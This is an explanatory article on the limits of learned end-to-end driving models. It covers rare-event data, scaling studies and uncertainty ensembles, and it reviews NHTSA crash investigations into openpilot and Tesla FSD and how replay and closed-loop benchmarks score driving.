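More recent tests simulate dangerous situations. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) cites results from Challenger, a set of generated videos in which other vehicles cut in, change lanes suddenly or come out of a blind spot. Leading end-to-end models had up to 26 times as many collisions there as in the standard nuScenes test. The nuScenes rates are often a fraction of 1%, so the increase may be less serious than that factor suggests. In NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test with oncoming, stationary and crossing vehicles, SparseDrive crashed in 28% of its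 runs.

The same paper describes a way to find such scenes automatically. Software imitates the driving model, searches for traffic that would make it crash, and turns the result into training video. Each model improved most on the scenes generated against it. Hard scenes that expose one model's weaknesses may therefore miss many of another's.

In published tests of earlier versions of openpilot, security researchers designed marks on the road surface that could make the software steer out of its lane, although a person would probably take them for dirt or repairs. The tests were done mostly on recordings and in simulators. Such patterns hardly ever occur by chance, so the tests do not measure how often openpilot fails in normal use. But they show that a model that steers correctly on millions of ordinary images can be badly wrong on one that looks almost the same.

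### What good drivers never record

Recordings of ordinary traffic seldom contain collisions, near misses or recoveries, as Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *TerraTransfer*. Chen and colleagues therefore expected openpilot's model to predict a path straight ahead even when shown a video of the car crossing the centre line. Training in comma's simulator addresses small errors of this kind, but not imminent crashes.

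*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), from Waymo and Google, measured how much worse imitation gets as the danger rises. It used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate network estimated how likely one of Waymo's planners was to crash, or nearly crash, in each segment. Behaviour cloning hit something or left the road in 4.35% of all test segments and in 9.74% of those rated in the most dangerous 1%.

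The researchers then combined imitation with reinforcement learning. If $d$ is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, the policy received the reward

$$R_{\text{collision}} = \min(d - 1,\, 0)$$

A car 3 metres away incurred no penalty, while one 0.4 metres away incurred a penalty of 0.6. A similar term penalised getting close to the edge of the road. The reward included no other measure of good driving, so the policy had to learn the rest from the recordings.

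In the most dangerous 1% of segments, the combined policy failed in 2.59% of cases. The best imitation-only policy, which was also trained in closed loop, failed in 4.21%, which gives the 38% reduction reported in the paper.

Despite this improvement, the combined policy failed slightly more often than the imitation policy over all test segments, 2.81% against 2.45%, although the difference is within the variation between training runs. It also covered only 88% of the distance that the human drivers had covered, compared with 97% for the imitation policy, so it may have avoided some crashes by making less progress. Other vehicles in the simulator repeated their recorded movements, and in 15 of 40 failures that the researchers examined, one of them drove into the policy's car because that car was no longer where the human had been. The policies also received the positions of other road users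 from Waymo's perception system, so the experiment did not test whether a camera-based model would have detected them.

Xiong and colleagues trained a driving policy without human demonstrations. In their simulator, one policy controls every car and learns from the resulting crashes and escapes over 2.4 billion kilometres of driving. A second network then learns from 1.83 million camera images to supply the policy with the information it needs. In realistic closed-loop tests, the combined system matched or beat earlier end-to-end models. The simulation gives the policy experience of dangerous situations, but the camera network still depends on recorded images. If those include no snow, the camera network may fail to recognise a skidding car, even if the policy has learned how to avoid one.

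### How much driving does a rare event take?

Suppose that some event, such as a mattress falling off the car ahead, happens once in a million miles. To record it 100 times, engineers need on average

$$\frac{100}{1/1{,}000{,}000} = 100 \text{ million miles}$$

Driving 100 million miles at an average of 30 mph takes 3.3 million hours, or 380 years of non-stop driving. At the same average speed, the 2.5 million minutes of video behind comma's latest world model cover 1.25 million miles. An event that happens on average once per million miles would appear in that video about once, and there is a 29% chance that it would not appear at all.

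comma's users have driven far more than this. Over the 400 million miles that the company claims, the event would have happened about 400 times. The difficulty is then to find those few seconds among millions of hours of uneventful driving, and to upload them before the device deletes the recording.

There are also many kinds of rare event. If a thousand different ones each happen once in a million miles, a car meets one about every thousand miles. A model can't be trained on 100 examples of each, so it has to handle most of them by combining what it has learned from other situations.

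### Does more data cure the problem?

Several large studies have measured how driving models improve with more training data. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used about 4 million recorded demonstrations, some 30,000 hours, from cars with cameras and lidar. In open-loop tests, the average distance between the predicted path and the human's fell smoothly. With $X$ as the number of demonstrations, the error was proportional to

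$$X^{-0.188}$$

Each doubling of the data reduced the error by about 12%. Scores in closed-loop simulation did not follow such a regular pattern. The safety score rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. The score for obeying traffic rules improved unevenly, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to causal confusion and to training that doesn't directly reward following rules.

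Naumann and colleagues increased the training data from 16 to 8,192 hours. The error at the end of the predicted path kept falling, but more and more slowly. From the fitted curve, they estimated that another 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000, and 5% would take 273,000. The curve's published values imply that even unlimited data would further reduce this network's error by less than 7%. A larger network reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours, so part of the limit was the size of the model.

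Naumann and colleagues measured how far the car drove before leaving the road in closed-loop simulation, on two highway routes with little traffic. The distance increased with training data up to 256 hours, then stayed at about one kilometre, even with 32 times as much data. A larger planning network didn't increase it either. The likely causes are compounding error, because the model had learned only from human drivers' positions, and the difference between real and simulated images.

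Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, reached a more hopeful result at Waymo with 447,000 hours of driving. As they increased the computing power used for training, together with the size of the model and the amount of data, the number of failed closed-loop scenarios fell along a predictable curve. If $C$ is the computing power, the number of failures is

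$$\eta(C) = aC^{b} + K$$

where $b$ is negative and $K$ is the number of failures that no amount of computing power would remove.

This is good evidence that larger models drive better in closed loop, at least when a perception system gives them the positions of everything around them. It is weaker evidence that they crash less, because a scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or if it travelled much farther or less far than the human driver. The failure rate can fall because the car keeps a more human pace, even if it causes as many collisions as before. The 447,000 hours cover 5.6 million miles, so the mattress would appear in them about six times.

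Baniodeh and colleagues also found that a model can learn by observing other drivers, and that ten miles of another vehicle's driving were as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstrations by the car's own driver. The model can therefore learn from other people's mistakes, including ones that a careful test driver would never make.

### Choosing the data instead

Adding examples of difficult situations works much better than adding more data of every kind. Zheng and colleagues added examples of two kinds of manoeuvre that their model handled badly, while keeping the total amount of data the same. For one of these, merging from a side road onto a highway, increasing the number of examples from 643 to 1,485 reduced the path error by 17%. According to their curve relating average error to the total amount of data, an equal reduction in average error would take about 2.7 times as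 much data of every kind. In earlier tests by Lu and colleagues on the most dangerous San Francisco segments, behaviour cloning failed in 5.79% of cases after training on 400,000 difficult segments, and in 9.74% after training on 6.4 million ordinary ones.

Large datasets helped Zheng and colleagues' model handle unfamiliar combinations of familiar situations. They removed all examples of two situations from the training data, one of which was steering around an obstacle at highway speed. A model trained on 50,000 demonstrations did poorly in both. With 2 million, it did about as well as in similar situations it had trained on, apparently because it had learned highway driving and avoiding obstacles separately. The test was open-loop. Highway driving and avoiding obstacles were also both common in the data, so the result gives less reason to expect that large datasets would help with something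 rare in itself, such as a mattress in mid-air.

A recent closed-loop experiment seems to show that training on examples of rare events can eliminate collisions, but the numbers are small. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, an Nvidia driving model, in scenes with roadworks, cyclists, unusual vehicles and complicated junctions. The original model collided in 58.8% of them. Further training on 10,000 randomly chosen recordings reduced the rate to 11.1%, and adding recordings of rare events reduced it to zero. The result was the same with partly synthetic recordings, in which software had generated the side and rear views from front-camera video. This could make ordinary dash-cam footage useful for training cars with several cameras.

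The percentages imply only about 18 test scenes, so the drop from 11.1% to zero is a difference of two collisions. Adding a second collection of rare events raised the count from zero to one. Most of the improvement came from the random recordings.

### Can the system notice that it is lost?

If a model can't handle every rare event, it could at least warn the driver. Filos and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar scenes with an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task on different samples of the recordings. Network $k$ gives each possible path $y$ a score, $\log q_k(y \mid x)$, for how likely a human would be to take it in scene $x$. In familiar scenes, the data force the networks to agree. In unfamiliar ones, each continues in its own way, so their disagreement serves as a warning:

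$$u(y) = \operatorname{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y \mid x)\big]$$

Suppose three networks score a path straight across the middle of a roundabout at −1, −1 and −12, and a path around it at −3, −4 and −3, where higher is better. The networks disagree much more about the first path (variance 27) than the second (variance 0.2). Either of the first two networks, driving alone, would go straight across. Filos and colleagues' more cautious method chooses the path with the better worst score, which is the path around, at −4 against −12.

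This raised the success rate at roundabouts from 20% to 42%, and on hills from 70% to 88%. In 50 scenes that led to a crash, the ensemble's disagreement four seconds before impact was a useful warning sign. A single network's density score was not, because a network can give a high score to a disastrous path in a scene unlike those it was trained on.

Even the cautious ensemble failed in 58% of its roundabout runs. Its networks learn from the same drivers, so if all the recordings share a gap or a misleading cue, the networks may agree on the wrong answer. Running five networks also takes about five times as much computing as running one, which is a heavy load for a windscreen-mounted phone.

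Delavari and colleagues' method needs less computation. Their network outputs both a steering angle and probabilities for 11 ranges of angles. If the network assigns one range a probability of at least 90% and the steering angle is far outside it, software moves the angle into that range. In simulation, this made the car's path up to 50% more accurate. But when the probabilities are widely spread, the software keeps the original angle, so the least certain cases get no correction. Delavari and colleagues also collected all their images at noon in clear weather, and they tested the car in a town where they had collected some of the training images. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the method performs in unfamiliar conditions, where the probabilities can be misleading.

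A warning is useful only if somebody can act on it. Filos and colleagues built a system similar to DAgger that queries the expert only when its networks disagree. Its success rate rose as it received more answers, though a network that keeps learning this way can lose earlier skills. The expert was CARLA's autopilot, which responds immediately, while a human driver first has to look up and understand the scene.

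False alarms are the other practical obstacle. A detector that checks the scene once a second and raises a false alarm once in a thousand checks would give the driver 3.6 false alarms an hour. At 30 mph, an event that happens once in a million miles would come up about once in 33,000 hours, after some 120,000 false alarms. Warnings about a blocked or dazzled camera, such as Tesla's, are easier to get right because the fault is visible in the image, but they don't cover a clear image of something the model has never seen.

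## What have federal crash investigations found?

Federal crash files contain some of the same failures that researchers provoked in simulators, including detecting a stationary car too late, a camera blinded by the sun, and running a red light. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation has opened cases on both openpilot and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). A case usually begins as a preliminary evaluation (PE), in which the agency collects crash reports and asks the manufacturer for data. If the problem looks serious enough, NHTSA upgrades the case to an engineering analysis (EA). According to Fortune (2022), this is the final stage, after which the agency usually decides within a year whether there should be a recall.

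| | PE26007 | EA26002 | PE25012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | comma devices and openpilot | Tesla FSD | Tesla FSD |
| Opened | September 2026 | March 2026, from a 2024 case | October 2025 |
| Subject | stopped or slow vehicles | glare, fog and dust | traffic violations |
| Devices or cars covered | about 30,000 | about 3.2 million | about 2.9 million |
| Crashes at opening | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Deaths | 3 | 1 | 0 |

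### Five crashes in cars with comma devices

PE26007 covers the comma three, comma 3X and comma four, and the openpilot software that runs on them. In each of the five crashes, a car fitted with one of these devices hit another vehicle in its own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four injured 11 others. Some news reports give 14 injuries, but that figure includes the deaths (Carscoops, *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths*, 2026).

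NHTSA learned of the crashes from a consumer complaint, from police, and from reports under its Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report serious crashes if a driver-assistance system was in use in the 30 seconds before the crash. Lambert matched four of the five report numbers to NHTSA's public crash data, but the fifth is missing from the released files.

The best-documented crash happened in February 2026 in Ascension Parish, Louisiana. Police had left an empty patrol car in the left lane of a highway, with its warning lights on, while they dealt with an earlier accident. A 2022 Toyota RAV4 ran into it, and two back-seat passengers in the Toyota died. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), which matched the police account to NHTSA's report, could not identify the other fatal crash.

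Some details of two more crashes are public. In September 2025, a 2020 Honda Accord traveling at about 82 mph hit the vehicle ahead on a Missouri highway, causing serious injuries. According to police and court documents cited by Honda, the driver had set the cruise control to 80 mph and fallen asleep. The federal form records the speed before the crash, so the 82 mph figure does not show whether the car slowed just before impact. In July 2026, a 2021 Toyota Corolla hit a stopped car near Mona, Utah, at about 56 mph.

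NHTSA has confirmed that the comma system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", though possibly not in all five. A device that was on was not necessarily engaged, because it can run and record while a person drives. The agency's preliminary view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". This could mean that the software missed the vehicles, or that it detected them but did too little. NHTSA has not found that the devices are defective.

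The agency is also examining the safeguards for cars with a comma device, and its opening document quotes comma's advertising. The company promises software that can "drive for hours without intervention", while its instructions require the driver to stay alert and ready to take over at all times. Both statements can be true, but the first encourages the overconfidence that comma once warned about.

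Neither comma nor Hotz, who stepped back from running the company in 2022, had answered journalists' questions when 凤凰网 reported on the case on 27 September. The company's main public response is therefore its own report on the Louisiana crash, in which it said the device appeared to be running third-party software.

### Whose software was driving?

That software was FrogPilot, a modified version, or fork, of openpilot. A fork may differ from openpilot only in its menus, or it may have a different driving model and different rules for braking, so two identical comma fours with different forks can drive quite differently. NHTSA suspects that forks were involved in some of the five crashes, including at least one of the fatal ones.

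Even when a car is running a fork, comma's original software may be at fault. If FrogPilot's developers had changed the code that decides when to brake, the fault might be theirs. If FrogPilot used comma's vehicle detector unchanged and the detector missed the patrol car, unmodified openpilot could well have the same fault. To distinguish these cases, investigators need to compare the exact version of the code and network on the device with comma's release.

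Investigators also need to know what was controlling the brakes. *Supported Cars*, comma's compatibility table, lists whether openpilot or the car runs the adaptive cruise control on each of 332 models. Where the car runs it, openpilot may have been steering correctly while the manufacturer's system failed to brake for a vehicle ahead.

The driving model matters less in explaining the Missouri crash. If the driver was asleep, the cabin camera should have detected it, and the software should have warned him and then slowed the car. 凤凰网 points out that investigators must establish whether driver monitoring was active, what it detected and how the software responded. They must also establish what the software was able to do. In cars where openpilot only steers, it can sound an alarm or stop steering, but if the driver is asleep at 80 mph, stopping steering is not obviously safer than continuing.

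### Why a stopped car is hard to recognise

On a highway, almost every vehicle in the lane ahead is moving at roughly the same speed as the car behind it. A driving system has to recognise the rare one that is stopped or much slower from far away, when it still looks small. A car 1.8 metres wide spans 0.74 degrees at a distance of 140 metres, about one and a half times the width of the full moon.

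One clue is how fast the image grows. To a car approaching from behind at 70 mph (31.3 metres per second), that vehicle looks less than 2% wider after half a second if it is doing 60 mph, but about 13% wider, or 0.09 degrees, if it is stationary. The difference is measurable, but small enough for noise, vibration or glare to obscure. Hazard lights and cones also help if the network has learned what they mean.

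Stationary vehicles are also difficult for a learned policy that controls speed, because few of its training recordings show a car approaching one at full speed and braking hard. Attentive drivers usually see a blocked lane early and move over.

In March 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates individual accidents but cannot order recalls, reported on two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system that uses radar as well as a camera. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit the back of a stationary vehicle at highway speed (NTSB, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*). The problem is much older than end-to-end driving.

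In the Philadelphia crash, a car ahead of the Ford swerved around two stopped cars. Moments later, the Ford hit them, killing both drivers. NTSB found no record of braking or steering by the driver or the system before the impact. A swerve like this reveals the obstacle late, so the following car has less distance in which to recognise it.

A car with a more sensitive detector would brake for more stopped cars, but also for more bridges, signs and shadows. Washington Examiner's *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving feature* reports that NHTSA's inquiry into Ford's BlueCruise found the system could falsely detect stationary objects at longer distances. In 2025, the agency explained that Ford had designed the cruise control not to respond to stationary objects at speeds of 62 mph or more, to avoid such false alarms. A car that brakes hard for a bridge may be hit from behind,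 but Ford's design relied on the driver to respond at the speeds where a missed object does the most harm.

### Braking from 70 mph

Early detection matters all the more because of comma's 2018 braking limit of 3.5 metres per second squared. The company's website still warns that openpilot limits its own braking by design, though without giving a figure. The international standard for adaptive cruise control has a similar limit at highway speeds, so comma's is not unusually low. A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking steadily at rate $b$ stops in a distance of

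$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

From 70 mph, this gives 140 metres at openpilot's limit and 61 metres in an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared. If braking starts with only a distance $s$ left, the car hits the obstacle at a speed of

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2bs}$$

| Distance left when braking starts | Impact speed at 3.5 m/s² | Impact speed at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 140 m | stops in time | stops in time |
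| 100 m | 37 mph | stops in time |
| 80 m | 46 mph | stops in time |
| 50 m | 56 mph | 30 mph |
| 30 m | 62 mph | 50 mph |

At 70 mph, a system limited to the permitted braking would have to recognise a stationary car from more than 140 metres away to stop in time. In the Shanghai tests, the comma two's distance estimates were good only to about 50 metres. If a system started braking at that distance, it would hit the car at 56 mph. It is not known how far away the current system reliably recognises a stopped car.

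If the vehicle ahead is moving, the gap a car needs to avoid hitting it depends on the difference between their speeds. A car doing 70 mph behind a lorry doing 20 mph has to lose 50 mph, which uses up 71 metres of the gap at openpilot's braking limit. If the vehicle ahead is stationary, the car needs twice that distance.

Raising the limit would help only if the software also recognised obstacles reliably, because with a higher limit a false detection would cause an emergency stop. The factory's automatic emergency braking can usually brake harder, but it acts only when a collision looks imminent. If it starts braking 30 metres before the obstacle, the car still hits the obstacle at 50 mph.

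In 2022 NHTSA reviewed crashes of Teslas on Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, at places where emergency vehicles had stopped. An attentive driver would usually have had enough time to respond. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. A car at 70 mph covers 250 metres in that time, and even at openpilot's gentle braking rate it could stop with 110 metres to spare. The braking limit is therefore a serious handicap mainly when both the system and the driver have missed the obstacle.

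### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

NHTSA opened an investigation (PE24031) into Tesla's FSD in poor visibility on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes. In one crash, in Arizona in November 2023, a Tesla driving into low sun killed a woman who had got out of her car to help at an earlier accident. The investigation initially covered 2.4 million cars. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA26002) and extended it to about 3.2 million.

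The engineering analysis concentrates on what the agency calls the degradation detection system, software that is meant to detect when fog, dust or sunlight has made the camera images too poor to drive by, and to warn the driver. NHTSA (2026) is examining whether the system can do this early enough for the driver to respond.

At 60 mph, a car travels about 40 metres in the 1.5 seconds a driver takes to react, and about another 45 metres while braking hard. The warning must therefore come at least 85 metres, or 3.2 seconds, before the obstacle, and earlier if the driver has been looking at a phone. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed before the upgrade, the system gave no alert until immediately before impact, if it gave one at all. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

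Glare is easy to detect in an image, but it is hard to decide how much is too much. Because glare can hide an obstacle, the software can't wait to detect one before warning the driver. It has to estimate whether the camera could see an obstacle if one were there. If it warns too readily, drivers will hear an alarm at every sunset and learn to ignore it. The car could also slow down until it can stop within the distance its cameras can see, as a careful driver does in fog.

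Tesla has updated the system and assessed how the update would have affected the nine crashes in the case. The company told regulators that the update would have prevented three of them, according to the Associated Press story in Newsday. Reuters reported only that the update might have affected three. Even by the AP's account, the update would not have prevented the other six. NHTSA is also examining six more incidents.

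The true number of crashes may be higher. NHTSA noted that gaps in Tesla's data labelling had prevented the company from consistently identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists no consumer complaints for the case, so the agency depends on crash reports, the press and Tesla. Drivers who took over in time may never have known that the cameras had lost track of the car ahead, and so would have had no reason to complain.

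### Would radar have helped?

The crashes revived debate over Tesla's decision to rely on cameras alone. In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for a document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests that someone at the company saw value in radar, but the request does not show what the document contains or whether Tesla's engineers agreed with it.

Elon Musk has called lidar unnecessary. He also argues that using several kinds of sensor makes a car less safe, because when radar and cameras disagree, it is unclear which the software should rely on. In 2021, Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, presented some evidence for this. He showed cases in which radar had contributed to false braking near bridges, and one in which the camera-only software recognised a parked lorry from further away than the older software with radar. Cameras are also cheap and, unlike radar, can detect the colour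 of a traffic light and the words on a sign.

False braking continued after Tesla removed radar. By February 2022 NHTSA had received 354 complaints of unexpected braking in recent Model 3 and Model Y cars, and it opened an investigation. Tesla switched to cameras alone during this period, but the complaints do not prove that the switch caused the braking.

For glare and fog, Musk's answer has been that Tesla's software works from the raw readings of the camera sensor, before the usual processing that turns them into a picture. This can preserve detail that ordinary processing would throw away, but it can't restore light that never reached the sensor. Meteorologists define visibility $V$ as the distance at which an object's contrast with its background falls to 5% of its original value. At a distance $d$, the fraction that remains is

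$$\frac{C(d)}{C_0} = 0.05^{\,d/V}$$

If visibility is 100 metres, a car 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast, and one 140 metres away keeps 1.5%. Better software can detect fainter objects, but each additional metre of range is harder to gain than the last.

Radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss. Sunlight doesn't interfere with radar either. Lidar supplies its own light, so it copes with a low sun, but fog scatters its beam much as it scatters headlights. Radar is therefore the more useful addition for the conditions NHTSA is investigating, although the cheap units in most cars have trouble with stationary objects.

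Sensor disagreement is also less of a problem than Musk suggests, at least in bad weather. If the cameras show an empty road but the radar detects an obstacle, the car can treat the disagreement as a reason to slow down or alert the driver before determining which sensor is right. This would produce some false alarms, but a camera-only car in glare may have no second signal to indicate a problem.

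The nine crashes are evidence that the cameras and the warning system failed together, but not that radar would have prevented the crashes. To test that, engineers would have to reconstruct each crash with a particular radar unit and the software that interprets its signals, then count the false alarms the same combination produced in ordinary driving.

### Red lights and wrong-way driving

PE25012 concerns cars that broke traffic laws with FSD engaged, mainly by running red lights or driving against the direction of traffic. NHTSA counted 58 incidents when it opened the case in October 2025, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. By December the count had risen to 80. Tesla's general position, PBS reports, is that the system cannot drive the car by itself and the driver must be ready to intervene at all times.

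The source of the reports affects which kinds of incidents the agency sees. Of the original 58 incidents, 44 came from consumer complaints, and only 3 of those were crashes. The other 14 came from company reports and the press, and 11 of those were crashes. Drivers notice when their car goes through a red light, and some write to NHTSA even if nobody is hurt. The poor-visibility case, which has no complaints attached, consists almost entirely of crashes.

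Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA recorded that Tesla had since taken action there. A failure that repeats at one place is easier to investigate than one in a dust storm, because engineers can drive the route again or replay images from it. The repetition also suggests that FSD misread the junction systematically rather than at random. But fixing the problem at one junction doesn't show that FSD reads others with a similar layout correctly.

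The incidents don't show why the software broke the law. It may have read the wrong signal, as apparently happened in Musk's 2023 demonstration, or failed to detect the signal. It may also have learned from drivers who go through lights that have just turned red. Better cameras might help it detect signals, but correcting behavior learned from drivers would require different training data or a rule.

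Both preliminary evaluations may continue for some time. NHTSA assigns a new number to any case it upgrades to an engineering analysis. None of the ten investigations it opened between 23 October and 19 November 2026 concerns comma or FSD, so it upgraded neither evaluation during those weeks. EA26002 began on 18 March 2026, so on NHTSA's usual timetable a recall decision would come by about March 2027.

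### From a crash to a fault in the network

To connect a crash to a learned model, investigators have to trace what the software did in the last few seconds before the crash. A comma device keeps road video and a log of what openpilot did. If both survive the crash, engineers can run the same network on the same images.

Suppose the replay shows that the car was travelling at 70 mph and the network first recognised a stopped car 45 metres ahead. Even an emergency stop would have been too late, so the fault lies in perception. If the network recognised the stopped car at 150 metres but the software began braking at 60 metres, the fault lies in the decision to brake, which hand-written code may have made. If the software commanded braking at 150 metres and the car did not slow down, the fault lies somewhere between openpilot and the brakes. A replay is valid only until the new software would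 have acted differently, because after that the recorded images no longer match where the car would have been.

Such an analysis can explain one crash well without establishing how common the fault is. NHTSA grouped the five comma crashes because they looked alike, so the fact that all five involve a vehicle in the lane ahead doesn't mean that this is openpilot's most frequent failure. The files also contain no count of the stopped cars that openpilot handled correctly. Comparing 5 crashes among 30,000 devices with 9 among 3.2 million cars doesn't show that comma's system is more dangerous, because the two cases cover different failures over different periods, and crash rates require a count of miles driven.

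Even the count of crashes is unreliable. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of its fatal San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from NTSB investigators. Tesla collects crash data automatically, but a severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits it. The Office of Senator Markey argues that the company's figures may therefore omit the most serious crashes. NHTSA also withholds parts of the crash reports from the public. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified further deaths in the federal records but question how much the public can learn from such heavily redacted files.

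The federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot began in 2021 with 11 reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles. By the time NHTSA closed the case in April 2024, the agency had found 467 crashes, 54 injuries and 14 deaths, according to Fortune (2024). The resulting recall strengthened Autopilot's checks on driver attention but did not require Tesla to prove that Autopilot could recognise a parked fire engine. When NHTSA closed the case, it opened another to investigate whether the recall had worked.

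This remedy makes sense for a Level 2 system, where the driver is supposed to catch what the software misses. But an investigation can then end with a recall and leave the driving model's weakness unexplained. PE26007 could end the same way if NHTSA concludes that better driver monitoring would have prevented most of the crashes.

A recall that changes how a car drives is harder to verify. Waymo's driverless cars had been passing school buses that were stopped with their red lights flashing, and the company finished updating the software in every affected car on 17 November 2025. When NHTSA returned to the issue a year later, it noted that most of the reported incidents had happened after that date. The agency is now investigating why the update didn't solve the problem.

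## Can recorded drives and simulators show that a model is safe?

A developer that changes a driving model, as Waymo did after the school-bus incidents, needs to find out whether the change works before the next crash. It can choose from five main kinds of test, ranging from cheap replays of recorded drives to drives on public roads with a person ready to take over.

| Test | What it measures | What it misses |
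|---|---|---|
| Replay of recordings | how closely the model's output matches a human's on real images | what follows from the model's own mistakes |
| Hand-built simulator | whether the model can complete a drive | the look of real roads and the behaviour of real drivers |
| Simulator learned from real video | the same, on more realistic images | events that the video doesn't contain |
| Closed track | the real car, with its actual cameras, brakes and delays | the variety of public roads |
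| Supervised road test | the whole system in real traffic | rare events, and what would have happened without a takeover |

### Why replay misleads

In a replay, the car always follows the human's path, whatever the model outputs. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, examined how well such a test predicts driving. They trained 45 steering networks in the CARLA simulator and had each one attempt 25 drives through an unfamiliar town in unfamiliar weather. They compared the success rates with the networks' steering errors on recordings from a forward camera. Among the better networks, the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Steering error therefore accounted for about 15% (0.39 squared) of the variation in their success rates.

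Two of the networks had similar errors on the recordings, but one completed most of its drives while the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. One bad second can cause a crash but hardly changes an average over two hours of video. When Codevilla and colleagues added recordings from cameras facing 30 degrees to each side, the correlation rose to 0.77, probably because those images resemble what a car sees once it has gone off course. comma's results show the same mismatch between recorded error and driving, since its off-policy model had the lowest error on recordings and drove the worst.

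Researchers nevertheless continued to rank driving models by replay, mostly on the nuScenes dataset. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) showed the weakness of this practice with AD-MLP, the simple model that has no view of the road. It receives 21 numbers describing the car's last four positions, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average path error over the next three seconds was 0.29 metres, against 0.37 for the best camera-based model in the comparison. Its planned paths collided slightly more often (0.19% against 0.14%), but the difference is only two or three cases out of 4,819.

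The command also revealed part of what the model had to predict, because the model received "turn left" if the recorded car moved more than 2 metres to the left within the next three seconds. Adding the command reduced the error from 0.35 to 0.29 metres.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right. They built a similar model, Ego-MLP, that doesn't use the car's past positions, and compared it with versions of two well-known camera-based models, VAD and UniAD, that also receive the car's own motion. They also added a measure of how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road.

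| Model | Path error (m) | Collisions (%) | Crosses road edge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going straight at the same speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| VAD | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| UniAD | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |

Ego-MLP scores as well as the others on the two usual measures, but worse on the new one than UniAD, which can detect where the road ends. Li and colleagues also fed VAD blank images, and its planned paths hardly got worse. When they input the car's speed as 100 metres per second, the planned paths became absurd. VAD had learned to rely on the car's motion and largely ignore the cameras, a fault that the standard scores could not reveal.

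More varied recordings make replay more useful. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a test built from a wider range of real traffic, AD-MLP had the largest path error in replay and also drove worst in closed loop. A bad replay score on varied scenes is therefore a reason to reject a model, although a good score is weak evidence that it can drive.

### How NAVSIM and Bench2Drive score a drive

*NAVSIM* (2024) still uses recordings but doesn't require the model to copy the human. The model receives one real moment and plans a path for the next four seconds. Software then moves the car along that path while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the score as

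$$\text{PDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

$NC$ is 1 if the car causes no collision, and $DAC$ is 1 if it stays on the drivable surface. $EP$ is the car's progress as a fraction of a rule-based planner's progress, $TTC$ is 1 if the car never comes too close to a collision, and $C$ is 1 if the ride is comfortable. A car that makes 80% of the planner's progress and does everything else right scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 92 points out of 100. If it leaves the drivable surface, it scores zero.

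*Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) lists the human drivers' score as 94.8. In October 2026 Xiong and colleagues reported 95.5 for TerraTransfer++, a new version of their system that learns without human demonstrations. The higher score doesn't mean that it drives more safely than people. The humans had full marks for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping clear of other vehicles, and 99.9 for comfort. They lost points almost entirely on progress, where they scored 87.5, so a planner can outscore them only by getting further in the four seconds.

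Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in CARLA, in which other vehicles react and the model has to live with its mistakes. It has 220 routes covering 44 kinds of situation. The driving score is

$$DS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} RC_i \prod_j p_{ij}$$

where $RC_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes and each $p_{ij}$ is a penalty, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. A car that does both and still reaches the end of the route scores 42. The success rate is stricter, counting only routes that the car completes without any violation.

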